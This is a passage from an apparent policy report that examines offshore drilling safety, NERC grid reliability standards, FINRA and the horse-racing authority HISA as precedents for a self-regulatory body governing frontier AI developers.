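In offshore oil, too, the threat of government regulation disappeared. In late 1991 the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that then oversaw offshore drilling, was considering a rule on safety management. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which both lobbies for the oil industry and writes its technical standards, asked the agency to wait while it developed a standard. The agency agreed and took part in the work. API published its guidance in May 1993, but it did not cover drilling rigs, according to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, as quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*. The government did not adopt a mandatory safety management rule until after the spill.

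That disaster came in April 2010, when BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 workers. The government then halted deepwater drilling by every company for several months. The commission's staff wanted a body like INPO that would audit companies and have the power to reward and punish them. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the staff also said a lobbying group such as the API should not run it. The commission's report said the API's lobbying compromised its role as a standard-setter, a concern that Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* also describes.

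The institute rejected the commission's wider criticism. Its director for exploration and production, Erik Milito, complained that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). His complaint was partly fair, since one company's failure does not prove that the others are careless. But INPO's founders had assumed that the public and Congress would not distinguish between companies, and the drilling halt had just shown that the government did not do so offshore either.

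In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the API. The Center collects accident data from its members and publishes a yearly report on their performance. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for an independent safety organization "with no advocacy role". The committee suggested separating the Center from the API and requiring every organization in the offshore industry to join, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further* and Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). When the National Academies later assembled a committee on the risks of offshore energy, they recorded one member's consulting work for the Center as a conflict of interest.

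Much less is known about the Center's effect than about Responsible Care's. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, finds the Center's performance indicators sound but its data too incomplete to show how safe the industry is. In 2024 the Center's members accounted for 78 percent of the hours worked on oil and gas in federal waters. Several important operators did not take part, and neither did many small companies in the Gulf. Cox, which had by far the most violations that year, did not take part either.

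Share of hours worked is also a poor guide to share of accidents. If companies outside the Center had twice the members' accident rate, they would have 36 percent of the accidents with 22 percent of the hours, and the Center's yearly report would miss all of those accidents. INPO had no such gap because utilities that ran reactors had strong reasons to join, whereas an offshore operator can ignore the Center and keep drilling under its government lease.

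## The North American grid (NERC): from voluntary to mandatory standards

NERC, which writes the rules for the electric grid, began in 1968 as a voluntary council. Like Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety, it could not punish anyone, and it relied on peer pressure until 2007, when its standards became binding under an act of Congress. The equipment, most of the companies and much of the rulebook stayed the same, so the grid shows fairly directly what legal force adds to an industry body.

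### Why one utility's lapse reaches its neighbors

Power plants have to produce most electricity at the moment customers use it, because storing large amounts is expensive. The power divides among all the available lines, and operators cannot choose its path. When one line fails, its power moves at once to other lines, including those of other companies. The eastern grid covers two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada, and a fault in one part can spread to the rest within seconds.

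Suppose four lines, each able to carry 400 megawatts, bring 1,200 megawatts into a city, with 300 on each line. If one line fails, the other three carry 400 each, which is their limit. If a second fails, the last two would have to carry 600 each, so automatic switches disconnect them to prevent damage.

The industry's central rule, the N-1 criterion, is meant to stop this sequence after the first failure. Operators must run the system so that it would survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, NERC's policy in 2003 gave them 30 minutes to prepare the system to survive another. In the example, they would have to reduce the flow from 1,200 megawatts to 800, which two lines could carry. If they couldn't bring in power from another direction, they would have to cut off some of their own customers.

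The utility that does this gets the complaints, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbors. Shared fate is therefore stronger on the grid than in the other industries, because it doesn't depend on public opinion or legislation. But the incentive to free ride is also strong.

### From the 1965 blackout to a voluntary council

On November 9, 1965, a protective switch disconnected one of five lines carrying power from an Ontario plant toward Toronto. The flow had exceeded the switch's 375-megawatt limit, which the operators did not know about. The other four lines shut down one after another within 2.5 seconds. The resulting blackout affected 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States, some of them for 13 hours, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

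Congress considered a bill in 1967 that would have given federal regulators authority over grid reliability. The industry set up NERC the next year, and the bill did not pass. Regional councils of utilities funded NERC, and its members voted on its standards. Utilities had reason to comply because they depended on their neighbors for help in an emergency, but NERC could not penalize those that did not comply.

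Large blackouts continued. A 1977 blackout in New York City affected 9 million people. In August 1996, two lightly loaded lines in the Pacific Northwest sagged into untrimmed trees, and for the next hour operators did not realize that the system was insecure. The blackout that followed affected 7.5 million people in the West. After each large failure, experts wrote a report with recommendations, but NERC had no effective way to track whether companies carried them out.

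Meanwhile, from the 1990s, federal policy made the industry more competitive by opening the wholesale power market to more companies, some with little experience of running an interconnected system. Utilities became less willing to spend money on reliability when it did not raise their revenue. Peer pressure had worked best among a small group of neighboring monopolies that had traded favors for decades, but by 2003 NERC's rules covered about 140 separately controlled areas.

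### August 14, 2003

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of FirstEnergy, the utility that owned Davis-Besse. That reactor was still closed because of the hole in its lid, so the Cleveland area had one fewer local source of power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the closure did not cause the blackout, because operators knew about it and could plan around it.

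At 1:31 p.m. another plant, on Lake Erie, shut down unexpectedly, and FirstEnergy had to import more power. At 2:14 the alarm software in its control room stopped working, so the operators received no warning as their lines failed. It took them almost an hour and a half to realize the software had stopped.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the region, could not see the problem either. An engineer had switched off the automatic trigger for a monitoring program while correcting an error, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. The program was not fully working again until 4:04.

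Just before 3:05, the system could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a FirstEnergy line touched a tree and shut down while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. At 3:32 a second line hit a tree in view of a trimming crew working nearby. A third followed at 3:41. Earlier that afternoon, the neighboring utility, American Electric Power, had called FirstEnergy about trouble on the third line, but an operator had dismissed the information.

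By about 3:46, the only way to prevent a wider blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. FirstEnergy did not cut it. At 4:06 an overloaded line from eastern Ohio shut down, and its power surged onto lines in neighboring areas. Many of those lines disconnected because their protective switches responded to the overload as if it were a short circuit. Seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped.

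The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand and affected about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The cut that FirstEnergy failed to make was about 2.4 percent of the demand that was eventually lost. The Task Force recommended shielding operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines, to make that decision easier in the future.

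### The rules that FirstEnergy and others had broken

NERC identified seven violations of its own policies.

| Organization | Violation |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line |
| FirstEnergy | Did not tell neighboring systems about the emergency |
| FirstEnergy | Did not use its analysis software to assess the state of the system |
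| FirstEnergy | Did not give operators monitoring equipment good enough to alert them to serious problems |
| MISO | Did not warn other regional coordinators of potential problems |
| MISO | Used out-of-date data to support decisions in real time |
| MISO and PJM, the neighboring coordinator | Had no joint procedure for problems near their common boundary |

None of these violations concerned trees, although trees had disabled the first three lines. NERC had no standard for tree trimming. FirstEnergy cleared its lines on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, but a consultant's study for the investigation found that normal practice needed significant improvement. An inspector from another utility would probably have found nothing unusual. Peer pressure can bring a careless firm up to the industry's usual practice, but it does little when that practice is inadequate.

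Some of the rules NERC did have were so vague that FirstEnergy could read them as permitting inadequate practices. NERC's members had drafted and approved those rules themselves. The companies also disagreed about how much power their lines could carry. FirstEnergy rated the line whose loss started the cascade at 1,310 units, while its neighbors and the two coordinators used 950 for normal conditions.

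NERC's enforcement was weaker than INPO's. Its regional councils audited companies irregularly, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. MISO had little authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO that authority. In 2003 no American agency had power over grid reliability comparable to the NRC's power to close a plant.

The Task Force thought that clear standards with mandatory compliance might have prevented the blackout. Better enforcement alone would not have been enough, since a fine requires a clear rule. The Task Force's most important recommendation was that Congress make the standards binding and allow penalties.

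A federal advisory panel had called for mandatory standards in 1998, and the Senate passed a bill in 2000, but the House did not. NERC supported the change. Even after the blackout, the energy bill containing the reliability provisions stalled in the Senate in November 2003, largely because of an unrelated dispute over who should pay for pollution from a gasoline additive. Congress enacted the provisions in August 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Binding rules can thus take years to pass even when the industry asks for them and has suffered the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent.

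### How section 215 works

Under Section 215, FERC certifies a single electric reliability organization. It chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. The law covers owners, operators and users of the high-voltage system whether or not they belong to NERC. FERC also approves NERC's budget, which electricity customers ultimately pay for. This fixed a weakness in the old council, which had depended on money from the companies it oversaw.

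A standard usually starts with a request that identifies a problem. A team made up largely of industry specialists drafts the standard, publishes it for comment and puts it to a vote. Voters belong to segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, so that one type of company can't win on numbers alone. The draft passes if three-quarters of those who signed up for the ballot take part and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favor. It then goes to NERC's independent board, then to FERC.

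FERC must give weight to NERC's technical expertise when reviewing a proposed standard. It approves the standard if it finds it fair and in the public interest, and otherwise sends it back to NERC (a "remand"). FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, but it cannot write one itself or edit NERC's draft.

Thomas's view that FERC cannot impose consequences for a poor proposal is a little too strong, because section 215 allows FERC to act against NERC to make it comply with an order. But FERC relies on NERC's expertise, so punishing NERC is an awkward way to get a better draft.

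The two powers came into conflict over line ratings, which FirstEnergy and its neighbors had also disagreed about. FERC ordered changes to the standard, and the industry's voters rejected the revision. In 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures so that a ballot could not block compliance with an order. NERC then gave its board the power to step in when voters fail to approve a standard that FERC has required. The board first used that power in 2024, after failed ballots on rules for keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected during disturbances.

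A similar ballot in an AI body with a dozen members would be even easier to block. If each member had one vote and standards needed a two-thirds majority, five companies could stop any standard. On the grid, generators, transmission companies and customers often want different things, which makes it harder for one group to control the result. Frontier developers are in roughly the same business and could all dislike the same rule.

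Enforcement starts with six regional organizations, listed in NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025). One of them, ReliabilityFirst, whose territory includes Ohio, draws its authority from NERC and FERC and combines enforcement with training and advice, according to its *Impact Report 2025*. Regional staff audit companies and propose penalties. NERC files each penalty with FERC, which can review it. The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the limit rises with inflation.

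Actual fines have usually been far below that limit. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a blackout in Florida the year before. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. It did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, whose annual revenue was about $24 billion, so the fine was roughly 0.04 percent of a year's revenue. The main effect of such a small fine may be to show managers and state regulators that something is wrong, and keeping the company's name secret weakens that effect. NERC has a reason for secrecy that INPO did not, since details of a utility's weak cybersecurity could help an attacker.

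### Winter preparation, from advice to rules

NERC did not use its legal authority to address every known danger. In February 2011, cold weather disabled or limited more than 200 generating units in Texas. The state's grid operator cut 4,000 megawatts of demand, which affected 3.2 million customers.

A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC staff found that much the same thing had happened in December 1989. The Texas utility commission recommended better protection against freezing after that event but did not make it mandatory, and over time companies let the work lapse. Many of the units that had failed in 1989 failed again in 2011. NERC had by then been able to write binding standards for more than three years, but it responded with a voluntary guideline on winter readiness.

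After another cold spell strained the south-central states in January 2018, staff from FERC and NERC recommended a mandatory standard. NERC was still developing it in February 2021, when a much worse storm hit Texas. Generating units froze or ran short of fuel, and the grid operator had to cut as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand to save the system, which came within minutes of a complete collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and FERC and NERC counted at least 210 deaths connected with the storm.

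Frozen equipment and fuel problems accounted for about three-quarters of the generating failures. According to the staff's report, about four-fifths of the failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures that the owners had said their units could handle. The companies' standard was their own estimate, which nobody had tested.

NERC's first binding cold-weather requirements took effect in April 2023, more than 12 years after the 2011 outages. They required generator owners to have winter plans and to train staff. Another standard required protection against extreme cold, based on local temperature records. FERC approved the first version of that standard in 2023 but ordered changes because the wording might let owners exempt themselves too easily on technical or commercial grounds. It approved a third version in September 2025.

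A generating company can recoup the cost of winter protection only during a few days of rare weather, and customers who lose heat bear most of the harm if it's missing. Companies that compete on price therefore have a reason to delay it. Advice worked for a while after the 1989 freeze because people remembered it. That memory faded before the rules arrived, even though an agency could have ordered a standard at any time after 2007.

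FERC's power to order a rule helps only if the agency uses it. Its staff accurately described the problem in 2011, as INPO had at Peach Bottom, and in both cases the missing step was a decision by someone with authority to act. Texas also passed its own winterization law in 2021, so the performance of Texas plants since then can't show the effect of NERC's standards alone. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC, still cited Winter Storm Fern, which struck in January 2026, among recent events and close calls as showing a need to put reliability first.

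### Results since 2007

No blackout on the scale of 2003 has occurred in North America since the standards became binding, but a smaller one occurred on September 8, 2011. The loss of a single line in Arizona set off a cascade that left 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Investigators found that operators had not prepared the system to survive that loss and could not see enough of what was happening in neighboring areas. Both were also among the main failures in 2003, before the standards were binding.

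NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reported that outages on the transmission system were becoming shorter and less severe, and that operators were restoring service faster. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC's 2026 report again found that the system had performed reliably in the previous year, with some measurable improvements, but that new risks were reducing the margin for error.

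Power plants have done worse. The same 2026 report found that conventional plants had a forced outage rate of 9.2 percent in 2025, compared with a rate that rarely exceeded 8 percent in the past (Utility Dive, 2026). NERC attributed the increase mainly to coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants. Most large coal units are over 40 years old, and owners now start and stop them more often than they were designed for. A reliability standard can require owners to prepare for the resulting problems, but it can't reverse the plants' aging.

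It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in transmission is due to mandatory standards. As with INPO, there are no non-members to compare with. Utilities also installed better monitoring equipment after 2003, and the blackout itself frightened them. In 2004 the Task Force recommended an independent source of data on reliability, but the best-known yearly assessment still comes from NERC, which also writes and enforces the standards. NERC does publish bad news about power plants, which counts in its favor, though it is less responsible for an aging coal plant than for a failure of its own rules.

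Violation counts don't settle the matter either. Companies report most violations themselves, so a rise in the count may reflect more carelessness or more honest reporting, the same problem Pate raised about nuclear plants. Many early violations were documentation failures. A utility could keep trees clear of its lines and still face a penalty process because it couldn't prove it had followed its trimming plan.

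The Task Force complained in 2004 that NERC's standards were often administrative and technical when they should have specified results. Making the standards mandatory worsened this at first, because companies put effort into building records to satisfy auditors. NERC and FERC responded by creating a simpler process for minor violations, and in 2013 FERC allowed NERC to retire 34 requirements that did little for reliability. An AI body with binding rules would probably face the same pressure, especially if it began by requiring written safety plans because they are the easiest thing to audit.

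### What the standards do not reach

Section 215 does not cover the gas wells and pipelines that supply many power plants, although fuel problems were the second-largest cause of the failures in 2021. It also excludes local distribution lines, where most ordinary power cuts happen. It does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line. Robb told Congress that demand was growing faster than supply. NERC can warn about that in its assessments, but companies, states and regional markets determine what gets built.

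The rules have also lagged behind new kinds of equipment. NERC's registration threshold made sense when there were few plants and most were large. Many solar, wind and battery plants were too small to meet it, though together they could affect the whole system. In 2022 FERC ordered NERC to register more of their owners.

Data centers create a similar problem as users of power. In February 2025, after a fault on a transmission line in the eastern grid, data centers disconnected 1.8 gigawatts of demand. A sudden loss of demand can upset the grid's balance as badly as the loss of a power plant, the kind of event the N-1 criterion was designed for. But the traditional standards apply to the companies that supply and transmit power, and for most purposes a data center is only a customer.

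## Securities brokers (FINRA): a private regulator under a government agency

Unlike the utilities, stockbrokers had legal authority for their organization from the start. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them set up a private regulator, now called FINRA, under the SEC.

### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

Brokers' self-regulation grew out of a Depression-era program that let industries write codes of fair competition with the force of law. Many dealers in over-the-counter securities, which firms trade with one another instead of on an exchange, wanted a code because dishonest newcomers and secret rebates were hurting their business. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, about 2,200 dealers approved the code and 44 objected. Its officials introduced examinations for salesmen but also stopped dealers from offering discounts, so the code protected dealers' profits as well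 as their customers.

The Supreme Court struck down the program in 1935. The dealers wanted to regain their legal backing, and the SEC, then a year old, wanted an organization that could help it police thousands of scattered firms. Its staff admitted in 1938 that they lacked detailed knowledge of trading practices in this market. The SEC drafted most of a bill, and a committee drawn mainly from large firms bargained over the wording. Smaller firms feared that "large Eastern houses" would run the new body and considered forming regional ones. The SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, told the organizers to build it from the bottom up.

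The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered with the SEC in August 1939, and 2,616 firms had joined by the end of the year, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. NASD had no rival, although the drafters of the Maloney Act had expected several such associations.

Membership was voluntary, but the Act made it expensive to stay out. It let the association require its members to give outside brokers only the terms they gave the general public, and that provision is still in the U.S. Code. If a dealer sold a share to the public at $20 and to fellow members at $19.50, a member could resell it to a customer at $20 and earn 50 cents, while an outsider would earn nothing. By 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered firms belonged.

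A commercial penalty for not joining brought in roughly four out of five firms, and Congress had to compel the rest, generally requiring membership from 1983. A broker's SEC registration now takes effect only when the firm joins a registered association, or an exchange if it trades only there (U.S. Code). In 2007 NASD took over regulating New York Stock Exchange members and changed its name to FINRA.

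### What the SEC controls

Douglas wanted the industry to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, quotes this passage in an essay on AI. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private bodies' rules and penalties. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the current procedure.

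When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft, and the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. Those proceedings must end within 240 days of publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. New fees and interpretations of existing rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

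The SEC must approve any rule FINRA proposes that is consistent with the securities laws. Those laws forbid FINRA to fix commissions or minimum profits, or to burden competition without a good reason. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, which FERC cannot do to NERC's. If FINRA fails to enforce the rules and has no good excuse, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, remove its officers or revoke its registration.

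Penalties go through a separate series of reviews. A panel of a FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry decides the case. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has industry and outside members. A broker who loses there has 30 days to appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty but can't increase it. The broker can then go to a federal appeals court.

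One broker's case, *Saad v. SEC*, went through every stage. In 2006 John Saad, who worked in Atlanta for an insurance company's brokerage arm, stayed at a local hotel after a business trip to Memphis was canceled. He claimed about $1,100 in expenses, using forged receipts for the flight and a Memphis hotel. His employer fired him. A FINRA panel barred him from the industry in 2008, the Council upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC upheld it in 2010.

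In 2013 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the SEC had not considered points in Saad's favor, including that his employer had fired him before regulators learned of the matter. The SEC upheld the bar again, and in 2017 the court asked it to consider whether a lifetime bar punished Saad or protected investors. The SEC upheld the bar a third time, and the court agreed in 2020, 14 years after the canceled trip. Saad could not work as a broker while he appealed, because an appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend a bar.

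Few respondents appeal this far. In one case, the National Adjudicatory Council fined a Utah firm, Wilson-Davis, $490,000 and penalized two individuals, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025). The firm and one of the individuals appealed to the SEC in August 2025, and the decision against the other individual became final four days later.

### FINRA's size and its board

At the end of 2025 FINRA had about 3,700 employees, down from 4,200 a year earlier after voluntary buyouts, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). They oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. FINRA charges firms mainly according to their revenue, trading and number of staff, and in 2025 its board approved $150 million in rebates to them. FINRA's budget assumes no income from fines, and employees' pay does not depend on them, so employees have no financial reason to impose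 them.

The table combines the annual report with FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| Year | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 235 |

In six years FINRA expelled 20 firms, or about one member in a thousand each year. This low rate could mean that the threat of expulsion deters misconduct, that failing firms close before FINRA acts, or that FINRA hesitates to use its strongest penalty. Fines in 2025 came to $77.6 million, an average of about $24,000 per member firm.

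FINRA's enforcement has become less active in some respects. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* reports a law firm's count of about 23 percent fewer formal actions in 2025 than in 2024. FINRA disputes a related claim that actions against small firms nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025. GAO reports that 18 percent of SEC staff left in fiscal 2025, including 22 percent of the division that oversees trading and markets. FINRA also lost staff that year, which matters because a supervised SRO depends on both organizations being competent.

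FINRA's board has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer, but several have worked in the industry or its regulation. They include a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler, a retired Morgan Stanley executive and two former heads of the SEC's trading and markets division. The chair comes from Raymond James, a large brokerage.

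Firms elect seven of the industry governors, voting in groups based on size. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) reports 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, and each of these two groups elects three governors. A large firm's vote therefore counts about 18 times as much as a small one's. The board appoints everyone else except the chief executive, who holds a reserved seat, so neither investors nor the SEC choose the public governors.

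### The Nasdaq quotation scandal

In the 1990s NASD both regulated dealers and owned Nasdaq, the electronic market where they traded. A Nasdaq dealer earned the spread, which was the difference between the price it quoted to buy a stock and the higher price it quoted to sell it. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 of the most active Nasdaq stocks in 1991. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Dealers in similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges used the full range of eighths. If every quote ends in an even eighth, the spread can't be narrower than a quarter of a dollar. At that spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again paid the dealers $250, compared with $125 at a spread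 of one eighth.

Prices alone could not prove that the dealers had an understanding, and some economists, including the Nobel laureate Merton Miller, argued that prices can cluster in a competitive market. But in a second paper, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that when newspapers reported the first one in May 1994, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Ordinary market conditions are unlikely to have changed that quickly in several stocks at once.

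The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in July 1996 and settled with them the same day. It said traders had enforced the pricing convention by phoning dealers who broke it and refusing to trade with them. In August the SEC censured NASD for failing to police its market. NASD had known about the convention for years without investigating it properly. It had also been lenient with large dealers who reported their trades late, while pursuing small firms whose rapid trading cost those dealers money. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

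The dealers' peer pressure was highly effective. A trader who offered customers a better price heard from his competitors at once, which is quicker than INPO's annual ranking. The pressure worked against the public because the dealers shared an interest in wide spreads, which their customers paid for. In nuclear power, the same pressure made the public safer because the members shared an interest in avoiding accidents. AI developers have both kinds of interest. They would all suffer from a competitor's disaster, but they would also all save money if their standards body set the threshold for expensive safety tests too high, and peer pressure could support either aim.

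The scandal came to light because quotations were public. NASD had the same data and more, but it was two professors who drew attention to the pattern. Similarly, researchers could assess Responsible Care only because factories had to report their emissions.

Before the SEC's findings, a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended separating regulation from the market. NASD created a regulatory subsidiary in 1996 and sold its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. It also agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board, and to let its staff decide whom to investigate without approval from committees of members. The Nasdaq proceeds created most of FINRA's reserves, which stood at $2.3 billion at the end of 2025. Reserves that large let FINRA act against the wishes of the firms that pay its fees, at least for a while.

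### Madoff, Stanford and the brokers who come back

Separation removed one conflict of interest, but NASD and FINRA still missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, and Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq. When his investment fund collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Allen Stanford's brokerage, also a member, sold customers certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua in a scheme of about $7 billion.

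FINRA asked a committee led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of GAO, to review its examinations. The committee reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given NASD credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue the warnings far enough, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within NASD's authority. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, and FINRA's authority covered brokerage, but the committee still thought examiners had come across facts they should have asked more about.

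The SEC did have authority over Madoff's advisory business, but its inspector general found that it received six substantive complaints about him between 1992 and 2008 and never investigated competently. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether private or public regulators are better. It does suggest that dividing authority between them can give each a reason to leave a question to the other. An AI body that could regulate the release of models but not how developers use them internally would have a similar gap.

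Everyday misconduct is easier to measure. FINRA publishes each broker's record in a free database called BrokerCheck, and Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used such records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* to study American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms the share was above 15 percent. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of that group found another in the industry within a year, so roughly seven in ten of those caught were still advisers a year later. The firms that hired the dismissed advisers tended to have more misconduct already.

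The study counted customer disputes that ended in a settlement, some of which may have been weak claims that firms settled to avoid the cost of fighting them. But the typical settlement was about $40,000, which is a lot for a weak claim. If 7 percent of today's registered brokers have such records, that is about 44,000 people, and FINRA barred 187 in 2025. Many of the 44,000 do not deserve a lifetime ban, but the comparison shows how much FINRA leaves to employers, some of which are willing to hire offenders. In 2021 the SEC approved a rule that lets FINRA require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside.

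These findings also count in FINRA's favor in one respect. Unlike INPO, FINRA publishes the records that its critics use against it.

### Captured, federalized, or both

Critics accuse FINRA of both capture, meaning that the regulator serves the firms it regulates, and federalization, meaning that the private body gradually turns into an arm of the government. The two charges seem to conflict.

The Cato Institute's essay focuses on federalization. It argues that a private body with power over who can do business needs close government supervision, both for fairness and to satisfy the Constitution, but that each layer of approval and appeal makes the body slower and more like the agency it was meant to replace. In its account, the SEC has gone from holding its power in reserve to being directly involved. The essay cites as an example a 2024 D.C. Circuit ruling that FINRA probably could not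 expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

FINRA's history suggests that the two charges are connected. By the time of the Nasdaq scandal, the SEC had held its expanded powers for nearly 20 years, but it had failed to prevent capture or stop the dealers' convention. Once the scandal was public, the SEC imposed new conditions on NASD. Failures of self-regulation thus helped produce the federal control that Cato complains of, and some of that control was a sensible response, as the essay concedes.

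Capture could be worse in AI because the regulator would have so few members. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, supports a FINRA for AI in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). But he says that a body with a handful of members should not let them decide which companies it covers, and that federal review would have to be more than a formality. Otherwise, three or four leading developers might agree on rules that burden the next company trying to catch up.

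Defenders of FINRA cite its cost, expertise and speed. Its members pay for it, so it needs no annual appropriation from Congress. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations, covering about 30 percent of its members, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular concern. But brokers can pass its fees on to customers, and Thomas concedes that industry funding does not require a private body. The SEC, a government agency, also charges transaction fees, which FINRA collects from brokers and sends to the Treasury.

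The case for expertise is stronger. FINRA processes an average of 885 billion market events a day, which takes specialized staff and systems. In 2025 it referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC and other authorities. Member firms also advise it on how a proposed rule would work in practice. In 1938 the SEC knew little about the over-the-counter market, much as governments know little about frontier models today. But NASD's knowledge of the Nasdaq market did not help investors while NASD declined to act on it.

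FINRA's speed advantage depends on the task. It can issue an interpretation immediately, and statutory deadlines limit the SEC's delay of a new rule to 240 days, though that would be a large part of the useful life of an AI safety test that needs replacing every year or two. Contested penalties can take much longer. Saad's appeals lasted many years, and a developer that spent even one year contesting a blocked release would probably have a newer model to sell by the time it won.

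## Horse racing and the constitutional limits on private regulators

In 2020 Congress gave thoroughbred racing a private regulator modeled on FINRA, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA). It put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of overseeing HISA, but gave the FTC less control than the SEC has over FINRA. Racing groups and several states sued, and two federal appeals courts now disagree about whether HISA may enforce its own rules. Congress would face the same dispute if it gave a private AI body the power to make and enforce law.

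### The coal cases

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. Courts derive this rule from the Constitution's division of power among Congress, the president and the judges. They reason that if Congress cannot give its lawmaking power to another branch, it cannot give it to a private group whose members are not elected and cannot be impeached.

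The Supreme Court worked out the rule on private regulators in three cases, according to the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025). *Schechter Poultry* (1935) ended the codes of fair competition that had given brokers their first legal self-regulation. The government had argued that the industries' part in drafting the codes made up for the president's nearly unlimited discretion to approve them. The Court answered that giving private groups legislative power would only make the problem worse.

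A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages for other companies in their industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers making the rules competed with the companies that had to obey them. Congress then changed the law to let producers propose prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or alter. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* in 1940.

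The producers had the same knowledge and interests under both laws, but under the second they no longer made the final decisions. When someone challenges a private regulator, courts still ask who makes the final decisions.

### A private regulator for racing

Before 2020, 38 states had their own rules on racehorses. The 2020 Act replaced many of these with national rules on doping, medication and track safety. It recognized HISA, a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware shortly before, as the body to write them. Anyone who owns, trains or treats a covered horse must register with HISA and agree to obey its rules. HISA divides its yearly budget among the states, and each state either collects the fees from the racing industry or lets HISA do so. Five of the nine directors must come from outside the industry, and no director may have a financial interest in the horses.

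HISA sends its draft rules to the FTC, which publishes them for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them. In doping cases, a private contractor investigates, brings the charge, decides the case and sets the penalty. The person punished can then ask for a fresh decision from an administrative law judge (a hearing officer inside the government), and then from the FTC. By June 2026, HISA's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

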